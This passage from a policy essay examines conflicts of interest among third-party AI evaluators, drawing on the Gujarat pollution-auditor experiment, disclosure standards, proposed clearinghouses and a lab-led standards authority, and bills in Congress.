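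A donor with shares in a lab has less influence over an assessor than a client who pays her invoices, but readers can allow for either only if they know about it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. The standard's employment check also misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Extending the disclosure rules to cover these would take very little work.

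An assessor's hope of being invited back is much harder to deal with. AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on the result, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for funding that continues after unflattering findings. But even if an assessor's pay is protected, a lab can punish her by giving the next model to somebody else.

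Independence rules from other industries don't fit AI assessors well. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI assessor whose only income came equally from the six White House signatories would get about 17% from each. Long bans on moving between labs and assessors would shrink an already tiny pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent lab employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who owns no direct stake in the company.

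### Who should pay, and who should license

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors' honesty comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 on an experiment with several hundred factories, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements, and later also rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

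The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the payment alone contributed. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a jailbreak. But the experiment was a controlled test of the arrangement that most AI proposals would keep, and that arrangement did badly.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a design similar to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, fund them through an industry fee and assign them to companies, so labs could no longer choose a lenient auditor. The fee would be opt-in, however, so a lab that expected a bad audit could stay out. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They don't recommend a particular payment model because there is so little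 evidence on how well any of them works.

According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies want to launch this authority by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. But the SEC supervises FINRA and approves its rules, while the AI authority would have no government oversight, and nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

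According to a Chinese news report, 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planners have considered Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as scientific advisers, though they hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. If Barnes took the job, she would advise the body that certifies organisations like her own. The report also mentions fears that the new body could shut out rivals, especially developers of open models.

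Brundage and colleagues would prefer a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that go further, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, by which time the labs could have replaced their models several times.

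A licence would show only that an assessor once qualified. The PCAOB and the Gujarat researchers both rechecked some of the auditors' work, and a licensing body for AI could do the same with red-team reviews by picking a few finished assessments each year and having other experts regrade a random sample from each log. An assessor who knew this might happen would have a good reason to read the transcripts carefully.
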